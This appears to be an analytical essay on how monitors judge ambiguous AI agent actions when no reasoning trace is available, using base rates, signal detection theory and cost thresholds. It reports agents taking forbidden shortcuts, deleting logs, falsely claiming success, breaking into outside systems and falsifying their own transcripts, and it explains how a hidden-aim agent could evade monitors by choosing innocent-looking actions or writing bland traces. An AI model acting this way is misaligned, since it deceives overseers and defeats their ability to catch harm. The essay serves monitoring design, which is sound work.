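# How monitors should interpret ambiguous actions by AI agents when there is no reasoning trace

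## What a monitor sees and what it has to decide

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task by taking actions, such as running commands, editing files or sending messages. Its user sets a goal and leaves the steps to the agent, which may work for hours with nobody watching. A monitor is a person or AI model that reviews the agent's actions and decides whether to flag them. Depending on the set-up, a flag stops the action before it takes effect, sends it to a human, or marks it for later review.

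AI models now do much of this reviewing. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, describes using a large language model to check an agent's work as common practice in its report *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026). METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reports in *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) that AI companies, third-party organisations and governments use such monitors. The monitors are meant to catch more than malice. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) lists mistakes, unauthorised actions and unsanctioned strategies among the things that monitoring should detect.

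A monitor always has some record of the agent's actions and their results. It may also have the reasoning trace (or chain of thought), the text in which a model works through a problem before acting. Models sometimes openly state their intent to misbehave in this text. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) cites models that wrote "Let's hack" or "Let's sabotage" before doing so. An action-only monitor sees the actions and results but no trace. Taylor (2026), in *Loss of Oversight*, calls action-only monitoring a floor, meaning that it works where a harmful action is obviously incriminating but is not enough on its own.

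Many actions are not obviously incriminating. An action is ambiguous when what the monitor can see fits both a harmless and a harmful explanation.

### An agent repairs a build

In an invented example, a company's software build (the automated process that turns source code into a working program) starts to fail, and someone tells an agent to fix it. The agent reads the error messages and changes some settings. It then goes outside its project folder and reads a credentials file, which holds passwords and access keys. The build passes, and the agent deletes a log before reporting success.

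An action-only monitor has the instruction, the commands and their output. At least five explanations fit:

- Permission the monitor cannot see. Last week the user told the agent, in a conversation that never reached the monitor, that it could use those credentials, and the team's house rules ask for old logs to go.
- A slip. The agent meant to open a settings file inside the project and got the path wrong. The log went the same way, in a clean-up command that covered more files than it should have.
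- A misread instruction. The user wrote "do whatever the build needs and leave things tidy", meaning within the project, and the agent took it as licence to look anywhere and remove anything untidy.
- A forbidden shortcut to the assigned task. The agent had instructions to stay inside the project folder and went outside it anyway, because the credentials were the quickest way to a passing build. It deleted the log because the log recorded this.
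- A hidden aim. The agent was after the credentials for some purpose of its own, and the repair gave it an occasion to collect them. Deleting the log removed the evidence.

The commands could be identical under all five explanations. Somebody could look up whether the agent had permission, since that is a fact about the company. The other explanations differ mainly in how the agent arrived at the command, and the list of commands contains very little information about that.

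The shortcut and the hidden aim call for quite different responses, but they are easy to confuse because both involve breaking a rule and covering it up. An agent that takes forbidden shortcuts is still trying to finish the job its user gave it, and the danger is in how far it will go. UK AISI reports a real case in which a configuration error had made a test of hacking skills impossible to solve, and the model kept trying to cheat until its activity set off a security alert. The model did no damage. A strong push to complete the task would be enough to explain its behavior without a hidden aim, but no one could have known that from the alert alone.

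Scoring a monitor requires sorting such cases into harmful and harmless, which is partly a choice. In the arithmetic below, permitted actions, slips and misreadings count as harmless, while forbidden shortcuts and hidden aims count as harmful. But a slip can expose a password just as a theft can, so a company that mostly worries about accidents would classify some cases differently, and the same verdicts would then get the monitor a different score.

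### Visible, hidden and unfaithful traces

With a trace, the monitor could quickly distinguish between the five explanations. If the agent wrote "the setup notes say to use the shared login" before opening the file, the monitor can check whether the notes say that. If it wrote "I'm not supposed to touch this, but it will get the build through", that is strong evidence that it knowingly broke a rule. Whether the monitor has this kind of help depends on which of three conditions it is in.

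In the visible condition, the monitor can read the trace, and the trace reflects what drove the action. Traces can be read with OpenAI's gpt-oss models, which anyone can download and run, and *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* asks those who host them to return the raw text by default. In the hidden condition, the monitor has no readable trace. In the unfaithful condition, it has one, but the trace omits or misstates what drove the action.

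These conditions depend on both the monitor and the agent. A developer may be able to read the full reasoning of its own model while a customer who runs the same model gets none of it, so the same action can be fairly clear to the developer's monitor but ambiguous to the customer's.

Hidden reasoning has at least three causes, and they matter differently for anyone trying to get the trace back.

The most common reason a trace is missing may be that the provider withholds it. Anthropic's *Thinking*, a documentation page for its Claude models, says that no setting returns the raw chain of thought. Customers can ask for a summary, which a different model writes. OpenAI has a similar policy for the models it hosts, with summaries for customers who opt in. Withholding the trace is a commercial and safety decision, and providers have changed it before. According to AWS's *Differences in thinking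 across model versions*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full thinking, while the Claude 4 models that followed returned a summary. In the build example, a summary is much better than nothing, but it is a second model's account and could leave out a clause the monitor needs.

A reasoning trace may also be missing because nobody kept it. On current Claude models, even the summary of the reasoning is off by default, so a company that never turned it on will find only empty fields when it looks back after an incident. The reasoning does come back in encrypted form, which lets the model continue from it, but people can't read it. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* explains that with the older o3 and o4-mini models, the system discarded the reasoning after each turn of a conversation. Newer OpenAI models can carry reasoning forward, but the system sometimes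 removes it, such as when a customer moves the conversation to a different family of models.

Finally, the agent may never have written any reasoning, in which case the provider has no trace to share. Claude models skip the thinking step on some simple requests, and some OpenAI models accept a setting that turns reasoning off (GPT-6.2 Astra does not). A model can also do some reasoning internally without writing it down, and this ability grows as the underlying models improve, according to OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026). Korbak and colleagues argue that models with today's standard design have to write out long chains of reasoning because they have nowhere else to keep the intermediate steps. If so, an agent would struggle to plan an elaborate plot without leaving a written trace, but opening one file and deleting another, as in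 the build example, takes hardly any planning.

Several recent Claude models write short progress updates between actions. Anthropic describes these as notes for the person watching the agent, as distinct from reasoning. Under the setting that returns summaries, a customer cannot tell the two apart, so a monitor could mistake a progress update for the agent's reasoning.

Unfaithful traces are harder to deal with than missing ones, because the monitor can't tell whether a trace is faithful. Korbak and colleagues point out that even when a task is hard enough that the agent has to write out some of its reasoning, it may leave out the incriminating part. Suppose the agent wrote "removing temporary files to leave the folder clean" just before it deleted the log. An agent following house rules would write that, and so might one that was hiding what it had done. The monitor should count the sentence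 as evidence of honesty only to the extent that an honest agent is more likely to write it.

Some researchers design monitors for the worst of these conditions. *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (2026) studies monitors meant to catch agents that covertly pursue their own aims. In its main tests, the monitors see only the agents' actions, because reasoning traces may be unavailable or unfaithful. The paper treats traces as a useful addition when they can be trusted.

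### Telling a lenient monitor from a poor one

Two numbers summarize a monitor's performance, whatever it sees. The hit rate is the share of harmful cases it flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless cases it flags. Neither is very informative alone. For example, a monitor that flags everything has a perfect hit rate, but it also flags every harmless case.

Many monitors give each case a suspicion score, say from 0 to 100, and flag whatever scores above a threshold. Lowering the threshold raises both the hit rate and the false alarm rate. Plotting the hit rate against the false alarm rate for every threshold gives a curve, and the area under it is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). The AUROC is the chance that a random harmful case scores above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Because AUROC covers thresholds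 that nobody would use, *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* mainly reports a partial version, which counts only the part of the curve where the false alarm rate is below 20%.

AUROC measures how well a monitor ranks cases. It doesn't measure where the monitor sets its threshold for flagging them, so it cannot show whether the monitor gives agents the benefit of the doubt. Signal detection theory is useful for measuring this. Psychologists first used it to study perception, for example whether a listener had heard a tone. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) explains the calculations and applies the theory to lie detectors, medical tests and juries.

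In the underlying model, suspicion scores for harmless cases follow a bell curve, and scores for harmful cases follow another of the same width, further to the right. Ambiguous actions have scores in the range where the two curves overlap. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the two peaks in standard deviations. The criterion, written c, is the distance from the threshold to the point where the curves cross.

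Both can be worked out from the hit rate H and the false alarm rate F. Let z(p) be the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left, so that z(0.5) = 0 and z(0.05) is about −1.64. Put the harmless peak at 0, the harmful peak at d′ and the threshold at k. Then z(F) = −k and z(H) = d′ − k. Subtracting one from the other gives

$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

and since the curves cross at d′/2, the threshold's distance from the crossing, k − d′/2, is

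$$c = -\frac{z(H) + z(F)}{2}$$

A positive c means that the threshold lies on the side of the crossing where flagging requires more evidence, so the monitor is lenient and tends to call doubtful cases harmless. A negative c means that it tends to flag them.

Now compare three made-up monitors:

| Monitor | Hit rate | False alarm rate | d′ | c | AUROC implied by d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 5% | 1.9 | 0.7 | 0.91 |
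| B | 83% | 17% | 1.9 | 0 | 0.91 |
| C | 60% | 40% | 0.5 | 0 | 0.64 |

A and B are equally good at telling harmful cases from harmless ones, even though A misses 40 of 100 harmful cases and B misses only 17. Lowering A's threshold by about 0.7 standard deviations would give it the same hit rate as B, and the same higher false alarm rate. C misses as many harmful cases as A but isn't lenient at all; it is just not very good at telling the two kinds of case apart. A high miss rate therefore doesn't show that a monitor is lenient, and judging leniency requires the false alarm rate too.

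A lower threshold, or an instruction to be more suspicious, would help A catch more. The same change would mostly give C more false alarms, and C needs better evidence or a more capable model. Stanislaw and Todorov give a parallel from the courts, where studies found that the wording of the instructions on reasonable doubt changed jurors' willingness to convict but not their ability to tell guilty defendants from innocent ones. In radiology, doctors who disagreed about the same X-rays differed partly in their thresholds.

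These measures rely on assumptions. If harmful cases vary more than harmless ones, which seems quite likely when they range from blatant theft to a single odd file read, the two curves have different widths and d′ changes with the threshold. For example, if the harmful curve is twice as wide as the harmless one and peaks 2 units above it, a threshold at 1 gives a d′ of 1.5 and a threshold at 2 gives 2.0, even though the monitor's ability hasn't changed. Graded suspicion scores can reveal this problem, unlike plain yes-or-no verdicts. Small tests also cause problems. If a monitor flags none of 50 harmless cases, its false alarm rate is 0, for which z is minus infinity. One common fix adds half a case to the flags and one to the total, which makes the rate about 1%.

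A positive c can be appropriate. Putting the threshold at the crossing point, where c is 0, makes sense if harmful and harmless cases are equally common and a miss is as bad as a false alarm. But if only one run in a thousand is harmful, nearly all the agents that such a monitor flags would probably be innocent, so its designers may want some leniency.

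## The case for presuming an innocent explanation

The main argument for reading ambiguous actions innocently is that harm is rare, which holds whether or not anyone trusts the agent. If nearly everything agents do is harmless, even a tiny share of harmless actions that look bad will outnumber the harmful ones. Most flags will then be false, and a monitor designed without accounting for this will overwhelm its reviewers with false alarms.

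The base rate is the share of all actions, or of all agent runs, that are harmful. Someone who judges a case by how suspicious it looks, without considering how common harm is, commits the base-rate fallacy.

### What a single flag is worth

Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect. There are two ways to write the probability that an action is both harmful and flagged: P(flag) × P(harmful | flag), or P(harmful) × P(flag | harmful). Setting them equal gives

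$$P(\text{harmful}\mid\text{flag}) = \frac{P(\text{harmful})\,P(\text{flag}\mid\text{harmful})}{P(\text{flag})}$$

The same holds with "harmless" in place of "harmful". Dividing one equation by the other removes P(flag) and leaves the odds form of the rule:

$$\frac{P(\text{harmful}\mid\text{flag})}{P(\text{harmless}\mid\text{flag})} = \frac{P(\text{harmful})}{P(\text{harmless})}\times\frac{P(\text{flag}\mid\text{harmful})}{P(\text{flag}\mid\text{harmless})}$$

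The last fraction is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the action is harmful than if it is harmless. For a flag, it equals the hit rate divided by the false alarm rate.

Suppose 1 action in 10,000 is harmful, and a monitor flags 90% of harmful actions and 1% of harmless ones. Out of a million actions, 100 are harmful, and the monitor flags 90 of them. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones. A flagged action therefore has about a 0.9% probability of being harmful, even though the flag multiplies the odds of harm by 90.

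This monitor is excellent, with a d′ of about 3.6, nearly double that of monitors A and B in the earlier table. Even so, more than 99 of every 100 flags are false. Catching every harmful action would only raise the share of true flags from 0.9% to 1.0%. To make half the flags true at the same hit rate, the designers would have to cut the false alarm rate to about 0.009%. The high share of false flags is the argument for a lenient threshold, although how lenient it should be also depends on how much damage a missed harmful action would do.

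Benchmark scores can hide all of this. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) points out that precision, the share of flags that are correct, depends on how common harm is, and that harm is far more common in benchmarks than it ever is in real use. On a test where half the cases are harmful, the monitor above would have a precision of 99%. The paper instead limits the false alarm rate to what reviewers have time for and measures how much harm a monitor catches within that limit. Some monitors can't meet such a limit. If 1% of harmless runs get the highest possible suspicion score, any threshold that flags anything will have a false alarm rate of at least 1%.

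### Why a second sign often adds little

One remedy is to wait for more evidence. The odds of harm after one alarm become the starting odds for the next. If the flagged action trips a second, independent alarm of equal strength, the odds rise by another factor of 90, which brings the probability of harm to about 45%. A third such alarm would bring it to 99%.

But two alarms are independent only if harmless runs that trip one are no more likely than other harmless runs to trip the other, and the same holds for harmful runs. Signs from a single agent run seldom meet this condition, because whatever caused one oddity tends to cause more. In the build example, an agent that read its instructions too broadly would be quite likely both to open the credentials file and to delete the log.

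The multiplier for a later sign should compare how probable that sign is in harmful and harmless runs that have already shown the earlier signs. Suppose that, among runs that trip the first alarm, 90% of the harmful ones and 30% of the harmless ones also trip the second. The second alarm then has a likelihood ratio of 3 instead of 90, and raises the probability of harm from 0.9% to only 2.6%. A reviewer who multiplied the odds by 90 again would put the probability at about 45%.

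A second look at the same record can still help if the first was hasty. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a monitor that blocks or allows actions by Claude Code, the company's coding agent, without seeing the agent's reasoning. A quick filter makes a yes-or-no judgement on each action, and anything it flags goes to a slower check that reasons about the same material. The quick filter alone flagged 8.5% of ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. With the slower check added, the monitor flagged 0.4% of ordinary actions and missed 17% of dangerous ones. This raises the likelihood ratio from about 11 to about 200. Even then, if 1 in 10,000 actions were harmful, about 2% of the blocked actions would be harmful. The 17% is a rough estimate because it comes from only 52 real cases.

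Evidence from outside the run is usually more useful than evidence from inside it. If the user confirms that they allowed the agent to use those credentials, that confirmation doesn't depend on the agent's habits or on how the monitor reads logs.

### Hackers and spies

The same problem arises in computer security. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson imagined a small office network that produces a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each leaving traces in about ten records, so only 2 in 100,000 records show an intrusion. Even a detector that catches every intrusion needs a false alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At that false alarm rate, a detector with a more realistic hit rate of 70% would have 58% of its alarms be real. If the false alarm rate is 1 in 1,000, only about 2% of alarms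 are real even when the detector catches every intrusion, and Axelsson writes that at this point "no one will care less when the alarm goes off".

Axelsson then compared this standard with published tests of real detectors. A few came close to meeting it, but several had false alarm rates ten to a thousand times too high, so between one in ten and one in a thousand of their alarms would have been real. Axelsson had no experiments on how security staff cope with false alarms, so drew on studies of power stations, paper mills and ships. Those studies suggested that most operators stop trusting an alarm well before half of its warnings are false.

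The calculation also makes bad monitors look accurate. When intrusions are this rare, the absence of an alarm is almost always correct, whatever the hit rate. A detector that never raised an alarm would classify 99.998% of records correctly.

Spy-hunting resembles monitoring agents more closely, since the suspects are insiders with legitimate access. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) assessed whether US government laboratories should screen their staff with lie detectors. It considered a hypothetical workforce of 10,000 people, including 10 spies, and assumed a test with an AUROC of 0.90, which is better than the research gave reason to expect. The shares in the last column follow from the study's counts.

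| Setting of the test | Spies who fail | Loyal employees who fail | Share of fails who are spies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict, to catch most spies | 8 of 10 | 1,598 of 9,990 | 0.5% |
| Lenient, to limit false alarms | 2 of 10 | 39 of 9,990 | 5% |

The test's d′ is about 1.8 in both rows. Only the threshold differs, with c at about 0.1 in the strict setting and 1.75 in the lenient one. The strict setting puts 1,598 loyal people under suspicion, while the lenient one clears 8 of the 10 spies. The committee called this choice unacceptable and concluded that the polygraph was too inaccurate to rely on for screening staff.

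It advised agencies that used the polygraph anyway to treat a failed test only as a reason to investigate in detail, and never as grounds for action against the employee.

This advice is sound for agents too, and easier to follow. The committee noted that doctors screen for rare conditions mainly when the test is far more accurate than the polygraph or when they have a better test to follow it with. The polygraph had no such follow-up, but a reviewer of agents often has one, such as asking the user about permission or checking whether the setup notes mention a shared login. Either check may take a few minutes.

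Monitors can also wait before responding. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* addresses the same dilemma, that acting on every signal is costly but ignoring signals makes the detector useless. It proposes "waiting-time" policies for responding to signals. With AI agents, waiting makes sense after a strange file read, but much less sense when the next step could permanently delete something.

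### How harmless agents come to look guilty

Rarity alone would produce false alarms, and agents also do many strange things for ordinary reasons. Anthropic's account of auto mode gives four explanations for a dangerous action. Three appeared in the build example: honest mistakes, hidden aims, and overeagerness, where the agent is trying to help but goes further than the user would approve. The fourth is that someone has hijacked the agent by planting instructions in a file or web page it reads.

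Anthropic wrote that it did not currently see agents pursuing their own goals in practice, and it tuned the monitor to catch overeagerness and mistakes, for which it had real examples. In one, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to somebody else. In another, a user asked the agent to clean up old branches (parallel versions of a codebase), and it started deleting branches on the shared server. Somebody who saw only the delete commands might well suspect sabotage.

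False reports of success, which look like lies, are even more common. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) measured their frequency on two sets of test tasks by comparing agents' claims with the actual state of the system they were working on. Agents claimed success in 3% of their failed runs in one customer-service domain and in 45–48% in others. Among coding agents that gave an explicit verdict on their own work, the rate was about 76%.

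These figures limit how strongly a false report can count as evidence of deception. It seems likely that nearly all of the false reports were ordinary errors, since the test tasks were routine, though the study doesn't establish this. If so, even if a deceptive agent always claimed success after failing, the likelihood ratio of a false claim would be at most about 2 where honest agents make one in 45% of failures. Where they do so in 3% of failures, it could be as high as 33. The same false claim can therefore be nearly worthless as evidence in one setting and fairly strong in another, so a monitor needs to know how often honest agents make false claims in the setting at hand.

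However, an innocent motive does not make an action safe, and Anthropic's monitor is meant to block dangerous actions under all four explanations. Overeager actions also fall between misread instructions and forbidden shortcuts, and the scoring convention used here counts forbidden shortcuts as harmful. Monitors therefore have strong grounds to presume that an agent has no hidden aim, since the base rate of hidden aims appears to be extremely low, but much weaker grounds to presume that it did not knowingly overstep.

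### Alert volumes and alert fatigue

Published figures from deployed monitoring mostly support the arithmetic. Anthropic's February 2026 *Risk Report* describes an AI monitor that checks at least 10% of the code edits Claude Code makes and the commands it runs for more than 90% of the company's employees. The monitor produces around 10,000 flags a week. At five minutes each, reading them all would take about 21 people working full time. Instead, another Claude model removes common kinds of false alarm, a summarizing tool condenses the rest, and a researcher reads the summaries and about 20 full transcripts a week.

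Neither the monitor nor the employees found any action in real use that would contribute significantly to the sabotage scenarios in the report. This suggests that essentially all of those flags were false alarms about sabotage, but the result depends heavily on the judgement of other Claude models, because people read only about one full transcript for every 500 flags. Anthropic tested the monitor on staged attacks and found hit rates of 91% to 100%, but it did not test the filter that discards the monitor's flags.

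More ordinary kinds of serious harm are less rare among flagged sessions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports on customer sessions from May and June 2026 that the company's safety pipeline had flagged and a model then graded. When users had approved actions by hand, 6.3% of the flagged sessions contained damage that the user hadn't explicitly asked for and that was as serious as deleting production data. When auto mode had reviewed the actions, 2.4% did. More than nine in ten flagged sessions contained no such damage, but a reviewer who looked through 50 flagged sessions would probably find at least one case of it.

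The same source reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of the agent's constant requests for permission. They can say no, since they reject 39% of the plans it shows them. It also reports that 62% have used a mode that skips permission prompts or have clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

Anthropic also commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. In each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission request with a plainly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Developers guarding their own code might refuse more often, since the testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, and Anthropic was arguing for replacing manual approval. The decline over a session seems more likely than the 13.6% figure to apply to developers, and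 it fits Axelsson's worry about operators who learn to ignore alarms.

The base-rate argument also suggests that leniency can catch more harm, as well as spare the innocent, because false alarms tire reviewers. If a strict monitor flags 90% of harmful actions but sends so many false alarms that its reviewers recognise only 17% of the harmful actions it flags, together they catch about 15% of all harmful actions. If a lenient monitor flags 60%, and its reviewers are fresh enough to recognise 80% of those, they catch 48%.

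This argument depends on people having to handle the flags. When auto mode blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and usually finds another way, so a false alarm leads to one retry. A person has to step in only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. When false alarms cause so little disruption, a monitor can be far stricter, and the case for leniency is much weaker.

Reviewers who expect real problems to be rare can also dismiss flags too readily. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that automated checks flagged some of the tasks used to train its models as flawed, for instance because a model could cheat on them. In some cases, human reviewers wrongly dismissed the flags as false positives, and the flawed tasks stayed in training longer than they should have. The company is now tightening its criteria for dismissing a flag.

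### When nobody knows the base rate

All of these calculations take the base rate as given. For a new model, it's a guess, and the conclusion is very sensitive to it. For the monitor with 90% hits and 1% false alarms:

| Base rate | Chance that a flagged action is harmful | False alarms per true alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.09% | 1,111 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9% | 111 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8% | 11 |
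| 1 in 100 | 48% | 1.1 |
| 1 in 10 | 91% | 0.1 |

Showing that harm is rare takes a lot of checking. If reviewers examine n randomly chosen runs and find no harm, the base rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 clean runs. At 20 runs a week, that would take almost 29 years, and developers replace their models every few months. Reading flagged runs is more efficient because harm is more concentrated there, but only if the monitor is good at flagging the kind of harm in question.

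Counts of known cases can also be too low because nobody looked. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real outside systems during security tests that were supposed to be cut off from the internet. It found the incidents by checking about 141,000 past test runs in which the models could have had internet access. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) objects to the company's assurance that it would notice if its models misbehaved badly, because it had not noticed these break-ins until events at OpenAI prompted a review.

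A later, much wider search supported the view that such events are rare. Anthropic scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. It found four incidents, involving seven runs (about one in 70 million), and nothing else as severe.

Yet when Anthropic rebuilt the circumstances of one incident as a simulation, the model involved, Claude Mythos 5, took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic is cautious about how far a simulation predicts real behaviour, but that caveat matters little when the gap is between one in 70 million and 80%. When an agent is stuck on a task it can't solve within the rules, monitors should start from the base rate for agents in that situation rather than an average over all of a model's work. That rate may be anywhere in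 the table above or beyond its last row.

A model's behaviour can also change quickly during development. Anthropic once discarded three days of training on a model because it had begun to game its rewards. In an experiment, the company trained a model on 80 tasks that were open to cheating, and afterwards the model was more willing to attack simulated systems for a better score than it had been before. A record of good behaviour from one version is some evidence about the next, but a change in training could make that record obsolete.

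Copies of a model share its flaws. Axelsson's two intruders a day were unrelated, whereas ten thousand copies of an agent have the same training and often the same instructions and tools. One of the four incidents consisted of four separate runs of the same test, all of which attacked the same real company. An average of one harmful run in 10,000 could mean one on most days, or none for years and then a day when almost every copy misbehaves.

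The number of flags helps to distinguish ordinary false alarms from a fault shared across runs. With 10,000 runs a day and a 1% false alarm rate, a monitor raises about 100 flags on an ordinary day. If a shared fault made every run harmful, it would raise about 9,000. A reviewer who cleared each of those because harm is rare would be relying on a base rate that no longer applied. Innocent causes can also produce a spike, such as a new template that sends every agent to an unusual folder. The spike shows only that something has changed, and someone has to examine a sample of the runs to find out what.

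## The case for presuming the worst

A security team can accept the base-rate arithmetic and still want to stop an agent that opens a credentials file for no stated reason. On the security view, a monitor should treat an ambiguous action as harmful until someone shows it isn't. Missed attacks do far more harm than false alarms, an agent with something to hide would choose actions that look innocent, and a missing reasoning trace may be suspicious in itself.

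### How small a chance of harm justifies stepping in

Let p be the probability that an action is harmful, given everything the monitor has seen. Stepping in when the action is harmless costs C_fa, the cost of a false alarm, and leaving a harmful action alone costs C_miss. On average, then, stepping in costs (1 − p)C_fa and leaving the action alone costs pC_miss. Stepping in is cheaper when

$$p\,C_{\text{miss}} > (1-p)\,C_{\text{fa}}$$

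and collecting the terms in p gives

$$p > \frac{C_{\text{fa}}}{C_{\text{fa}} + C_{\text{miss}}}$$

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives this threshold for machine-learning classifiers whose errors have unequal costs, and warns against cost figures that make no economic sense. Each cost here should include only the extra cost of making the wrong choice instead of the right one. If the company pays a reviewer's salary regardless of what the monitor flags, neither figure should include it.

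The rule can justify a pause even when harm is unlikely. If missing a harmful action is 1,000 times as bad as pausing a harmless one, the threshold for pausing is a 1/1,001 chance of harm, or about 0.1%. The flagged action in the earlier example has a 0.9% chance of being harmful, so the expected harm from leaving it alone is about nine times that from pausing it. A reviewer should therefore pause the action even though it is almost certainly innocent.

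The same flag doesn't justify a harsher response. If shutting down an innocent agent causes a loss of 50, the threshold for a shutdown is 50/1,050, or about 4.8%, and 0.9% is well below that. The threshold therefore depends on the response, even for someone who fully accepts the security view. It also depends on the action, because the potential harm grows with the agent's access and the stakes of its task, as UK AISI notes.

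In July 2026, agents running a cybersecurity benchmark at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that its current monitor of reasoning traces, had it been running, would have alerted the company's security team more than a day before the break-in. A needless alert would have taken up perhaps an hour of somebody's time. The break-in did far more harm and led, among much else, to outside investigators spending six days at OpenAI's offices.

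But the rule depends on intervention preventing the harm, and a pause does that only if whoever examines the paused action can recognise the harm. If they recognise only a share q of harmful actions, the benefit of pausing shrinks to qC_miss, and the threshold becomes C_fa/(C_fa + qC_miss). With q at 50%, the threshold is about 0.2%. With q at 10%, it is about 1%, and the 0.9% flag no longer justifies even a pause.

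The harm from a miss is also a guess, and a high enough guess outweighs every other consideration. If a miss is a million times as harmful as a pause, the threshold for pausing is a probability of about one in a million. With a base rate of 1 in 10,000, every action exceeds that threshold before the monitor has looked at it. Pausing every action would be absurd for a coding agent, but many companies treat large bank transfers in roughly this way, requiring a second signature however trustworthy the employee. For a few very dangerous actions, it is sensible to require approval in advance or withhold access, and then the monitor's interpretation of the agent hardly matters.

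Pausing an agent can also do harm. For example, stopping one halfway through moving a database might do more damage than letting it finish.

### Harmful actions that look innocent

The base-rate calculation treated the hit rate as fixed, but an agent with a hidden aim can partly control it. If several actions would serve that aim and one of them also has an innocent explanation, the agent has good reason to choose that one. A monitor should therefore expect a harmful agent to act ambiguously, which makes an innocent explanation much less reassuring than it seems.

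Suppose this preference cuts the monitor's hit rate from 90% to 10%, while its false alarm rate stays at 1%. The likelihood ratio of a flag then drops from 90 to 10. With a base rate of 1 in 10,000, a flagged action now has a 0.1% chance of being harmful, which is almost exactly the probability at which pausing and not pausing are equally good choices.

The absence of a flag also loses nearly all of its value. With the 90% hit rate, it reduced the odds of harm by about 90% (0.10/0.99). With the 10% hit rate, it reduces them by only 9% (0.90/0.99), and 90 of every 100 harmful actions pass unflagged. A long clean record is therefore poor evidence that a careful agent is harmless, though it would be fairly good evidence if the agent were careless.

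This is a strong argument against trusting a monitor that raises no flags, but a weaker one for making the monitor stricter. In the bell-curve model, the change reduces d′ from 3.6 to 1.0. Lowering the threshold enough to restore the 90% hit rate would mean flagging about 59% of harmless actions. A flag would then have a likelihood ratio of only 1.5, and the chance that a flagged action is harmful would be 0.015%, too low to justify a pause.

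However, an ambiguous action looks innocent only because harmless agents sometimes take it too, so a harmful agent that takes it much more often will stand out. If 1% of harmless runs include an unexplained read of a credentials file, a harmful agent that did this in every run would produce a likelihood ratio of 100. To keep the ratio down to 10, it could do so in only one run in ten. Blending in therefore requires the agent to behave like a harmless one most of the time, which limits the harm it can do. This limit offers little protection when a single theft is enough to cause serious harm.

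The argument also applies only to agents that expect somebody to look and have a reason to care. It doesn't cover slips or misread instructions, because an agent doesn't choose how to disguise a mistake it didn't mean to make. But some agents do seem to care. Henry reports METR's finding that the agents in the Hugging Face incident researched how to falsify, edit or delete their own transcripts because they believed a scorer would read them. METR judged that about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained successful falsifications. All were small, but METR couldn't rule out better ones that it had missed. Since the agents were apparently worried about their test scores, the finding is better evidence about agents that take forbidden shortcuts than about agents with long-term hidden aims.

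### When a missing trace is evidence

A monitor can treat a missing trace like any other piece of evidence. The likelihood ratio is the share of harmful actions that lack a trace divided by the share of harmless actions that lack one. If the provider withholds every trace, both shares are 100% and the ratio is 1. The trace might have cleared or incriminated the agent, but its absence is no reason to think worse of the agent. The same is true if a company never turned on the setting that keeps summaries.

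The ratio can be above 1 if the agent has some choice about leaving a trace. Suppose half of harmful actions come without a trace, compared with 5% of harmless actions. The ratio is then 10, and a missing trace would raise the chance that the flagged action is harmful from 0.9% to about 8%, which is high enough to justify a shutdown given the costs above.

That calculation depends heavily on the 5% figure, which has to be the share of flagged harmless actions that lack a trace. The share could be higher, because some models skip their reasoning on simple requests. If 30% of the flagged harmless actions were quick steps of this kind, the ratio would be 1.7 and the chance of harm about 1.5%, enough to justify a pause but not a shutdown. The inference could also become less reliable once agents know about it. If a missing trace counts against an agent, having one must count slightly in its favour,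 so a harmful agent that understood this would have a reason to write a bland one.

It is uncertain whether today's agents have much choice about how readable their reasoning is. OpenAI finds its models' reasoning generally interpretable and easy to monitor, but warns that this may break down. Developers can also remove the choice through a model's design. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) describes press reports that OpenAI built its Astra model with a new architecture that could make its reasoning harder to monitor. ("Neuralese" is a nickname for reasoning in a form that people can't read.) If a model does much of its reasoning that way in every run, a thin trace results from its design and isn't evidence about any particular action.

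American courts have a rule for a similar problem, which is what to infer when one side in a lawsuit has lost or destroyed evidence. Since December 2015, Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure has set out the steps for electronic records:

1. The party should have kept the records for the lawsuit, lost them because it failed to take reasonable steps, and cannot restore or replace them. Otherwise the rule provides no remedy.
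2. If the loss harms the other side, the court may order measures to repair that harm, but no more than necessary.
3. Only if the court finds that the party intended to deprive the other side of the records may it presume that they were unfavourable, or tell a jury that it may or must presume so. This presumption is called an adverse inference.

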